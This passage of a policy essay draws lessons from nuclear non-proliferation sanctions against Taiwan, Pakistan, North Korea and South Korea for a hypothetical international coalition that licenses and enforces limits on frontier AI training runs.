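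Taiwan promised in 1976 to stop similar nuclear work, then secretly continued. Hufbauer and colleagues originally counted this as a success, while Pape counts it as a failure because Taiwan broke its promise. The programme ended only in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected to the United States with evidence of it and Washington insisted that Taiwan shut down the reactor involved. Taiwan's dependence on the United States made it give way each time it was caught, but did not stop it from continuing the work in secret.

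Pakistan had begun its nuclear weapons programme in 1972, before the American laws existed. The United States cut off aid in April 1979. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Washington needed Pakistan's help to supply the Afghan resistance. By 1981 Congress had allowed a waiver and a new aid package worth $3.2 billion. American presidents continued the aid until 1990, when the Soviet army had left Afghanistan and President George H. W. Bush would no longer certify that Pakistan had no bomb. For most of the 1980s, the two countries depended on each other. A licensing coalition could face the same problem if its members needed a shipping route or military base controlled by the state hosting an unlicensed training run.

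North Korea had almost no dealings with the United States to lose. Hufbauer and colleagues noted that by 2007, long-standing US sanctions had left Washington little economic leverage over North Korea, and its partners were reluctant to impose stiff sanctions of their own. North Korea had tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006. Millar, Lopez and colleagues (2020), in *From Crisis to Opportunity*, count nearly three decades of US and UN sanctions, yet in 2020 the country was still producing highly enriched uranium and paraded what looked like a large new intercontinental missile.

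Millar and colleagues write that the policy had some limited success earlier, when it included economic and political incentives. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors, and the freeze lasted about eight years. Hufbauer and colleagues count the sanctions threat that preceded the deal among their nine successful threats, although North Korea had tested a bomb by the time they published. A coalition could likewise count pausing an unlicensed training run as a success even if the pause lasted only a few years.

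Miller (2019) recommends that governments provide prompt and meaningful sanctions relief once a target has agreed to a bargain, perhaps using export credits, and that they stop withholding relief over unrelated disputes. For AI, this would mean restoring chip deliveries as soon as inspectors confirmed that a training run had ended, even if the target's record on human rights or trade had not improved.

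### What carries over to AI training

The nuclear record is most encouraging about targets that depend on the coalition. A Gulf state that imports its chips and rents foreign cloud services is in much the same position as South Korea in 1975, because a few suppliers can withhold something it also wants for lawful purposes. The United States and China don't depend on the rest of a coalition as South Korea depended on Washington, so the record is discouraging about them. If one of them led the coalition and the other was the target, the closest comparison would be the attempts against hostile states, of which two in nearly fifty succeeded.

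A state's dependence on the coalition can also shrink. The sanctions threat that Miller studied took several decades to prove effective, and the United States remained a leading source of aid, finance and military protection throughout. A state that builds its own chip factories, or finds a supplier outside the coalition, could escape the threat sooner.

Speed is a more serious difference. In the eight cases that Pape accepts or leaves open, the sanctions took 14 months on average to work. About half of all TIES cases were over within a year, but a large training run takes about three months. South Korea gave up its plant before it was built, and the United States had years to catch Taiwan. The equivalent stage for AI is when a state orders its chips or starts building a data centre. Once the chips are in place, only Miller's finding about deterrence is much help, because he also finds that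 sanctions have rarely stopped a programme already in progress.

The nuclear programmes were government projects, so the government that would suffer the sanctions also decided whether to go on. A private developer might expect to keep most of the profit from a new model while the rest of the country suffered under the sanctions. Its government might not know about the training run until another state complained. This could make the developer harder to deter but make it easier for the government to comply. A government with no stake in the company loses little by shutting the run down, so the demand looks more like the modest ones that succeeded 51 per cent of the time. If the government sees the company as vital to its security, the success rate for major demands is the better guide.

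The threat Miller describes also had a long-established treaty and decades of enforcement behind it. Kaplow (2014) argues that an institution's track record affects later compliance where states keep the rules only if others do, and finds strong support for this in data on violations of the nuclear rules. Restraint in AI would depend on reciprocity at least as much. Kaplow (2015) adds that states deciding whether to punish a violator look at which related treaties it has joined, because its memberships indicate its real intentions and whether enforcement is likely to succeed. A new licensing regime would have no track record and few related agreements from which to judge a violator's intentions.

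The 1976 law also depended on later politicians to uphold it. One contributor to the ISSF roundtable wonders whether Congress could still play such a role when the two parties are so divided, and cites President Trump's withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal as an example of the temptation to abandon a predecessor's commitment. Any coalition that relies on American legislation to make its threat believable could face the same problem.

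Finally, states can benefit from nuclear power without building a bomb. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, finds that states with nuclear energy programmes are no more likely than others to seek weapons. Their reactors attract monitoring that can expose secret weapons work, and having reactors also gives these states more to lose from sanctions. Supervised access to chips and existing AI models could have a similar effect if a country's hospitals and companies came to rely on a supply that the coalition could cut off.

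But lawful and forbidden uses are much harder to separate in AI. South Korea could give up the French plant and still generate electricity. A frontier training run produces the commercial product itself, and the same model may write software, design drugs and plan military operations. A government that gives up the run also gives up the civilian benefits of a more capable model, so sanctions have to outweigh a larger gain. Coalition members would want those benefits too, and some of their own companies would seek licences to pursue them.
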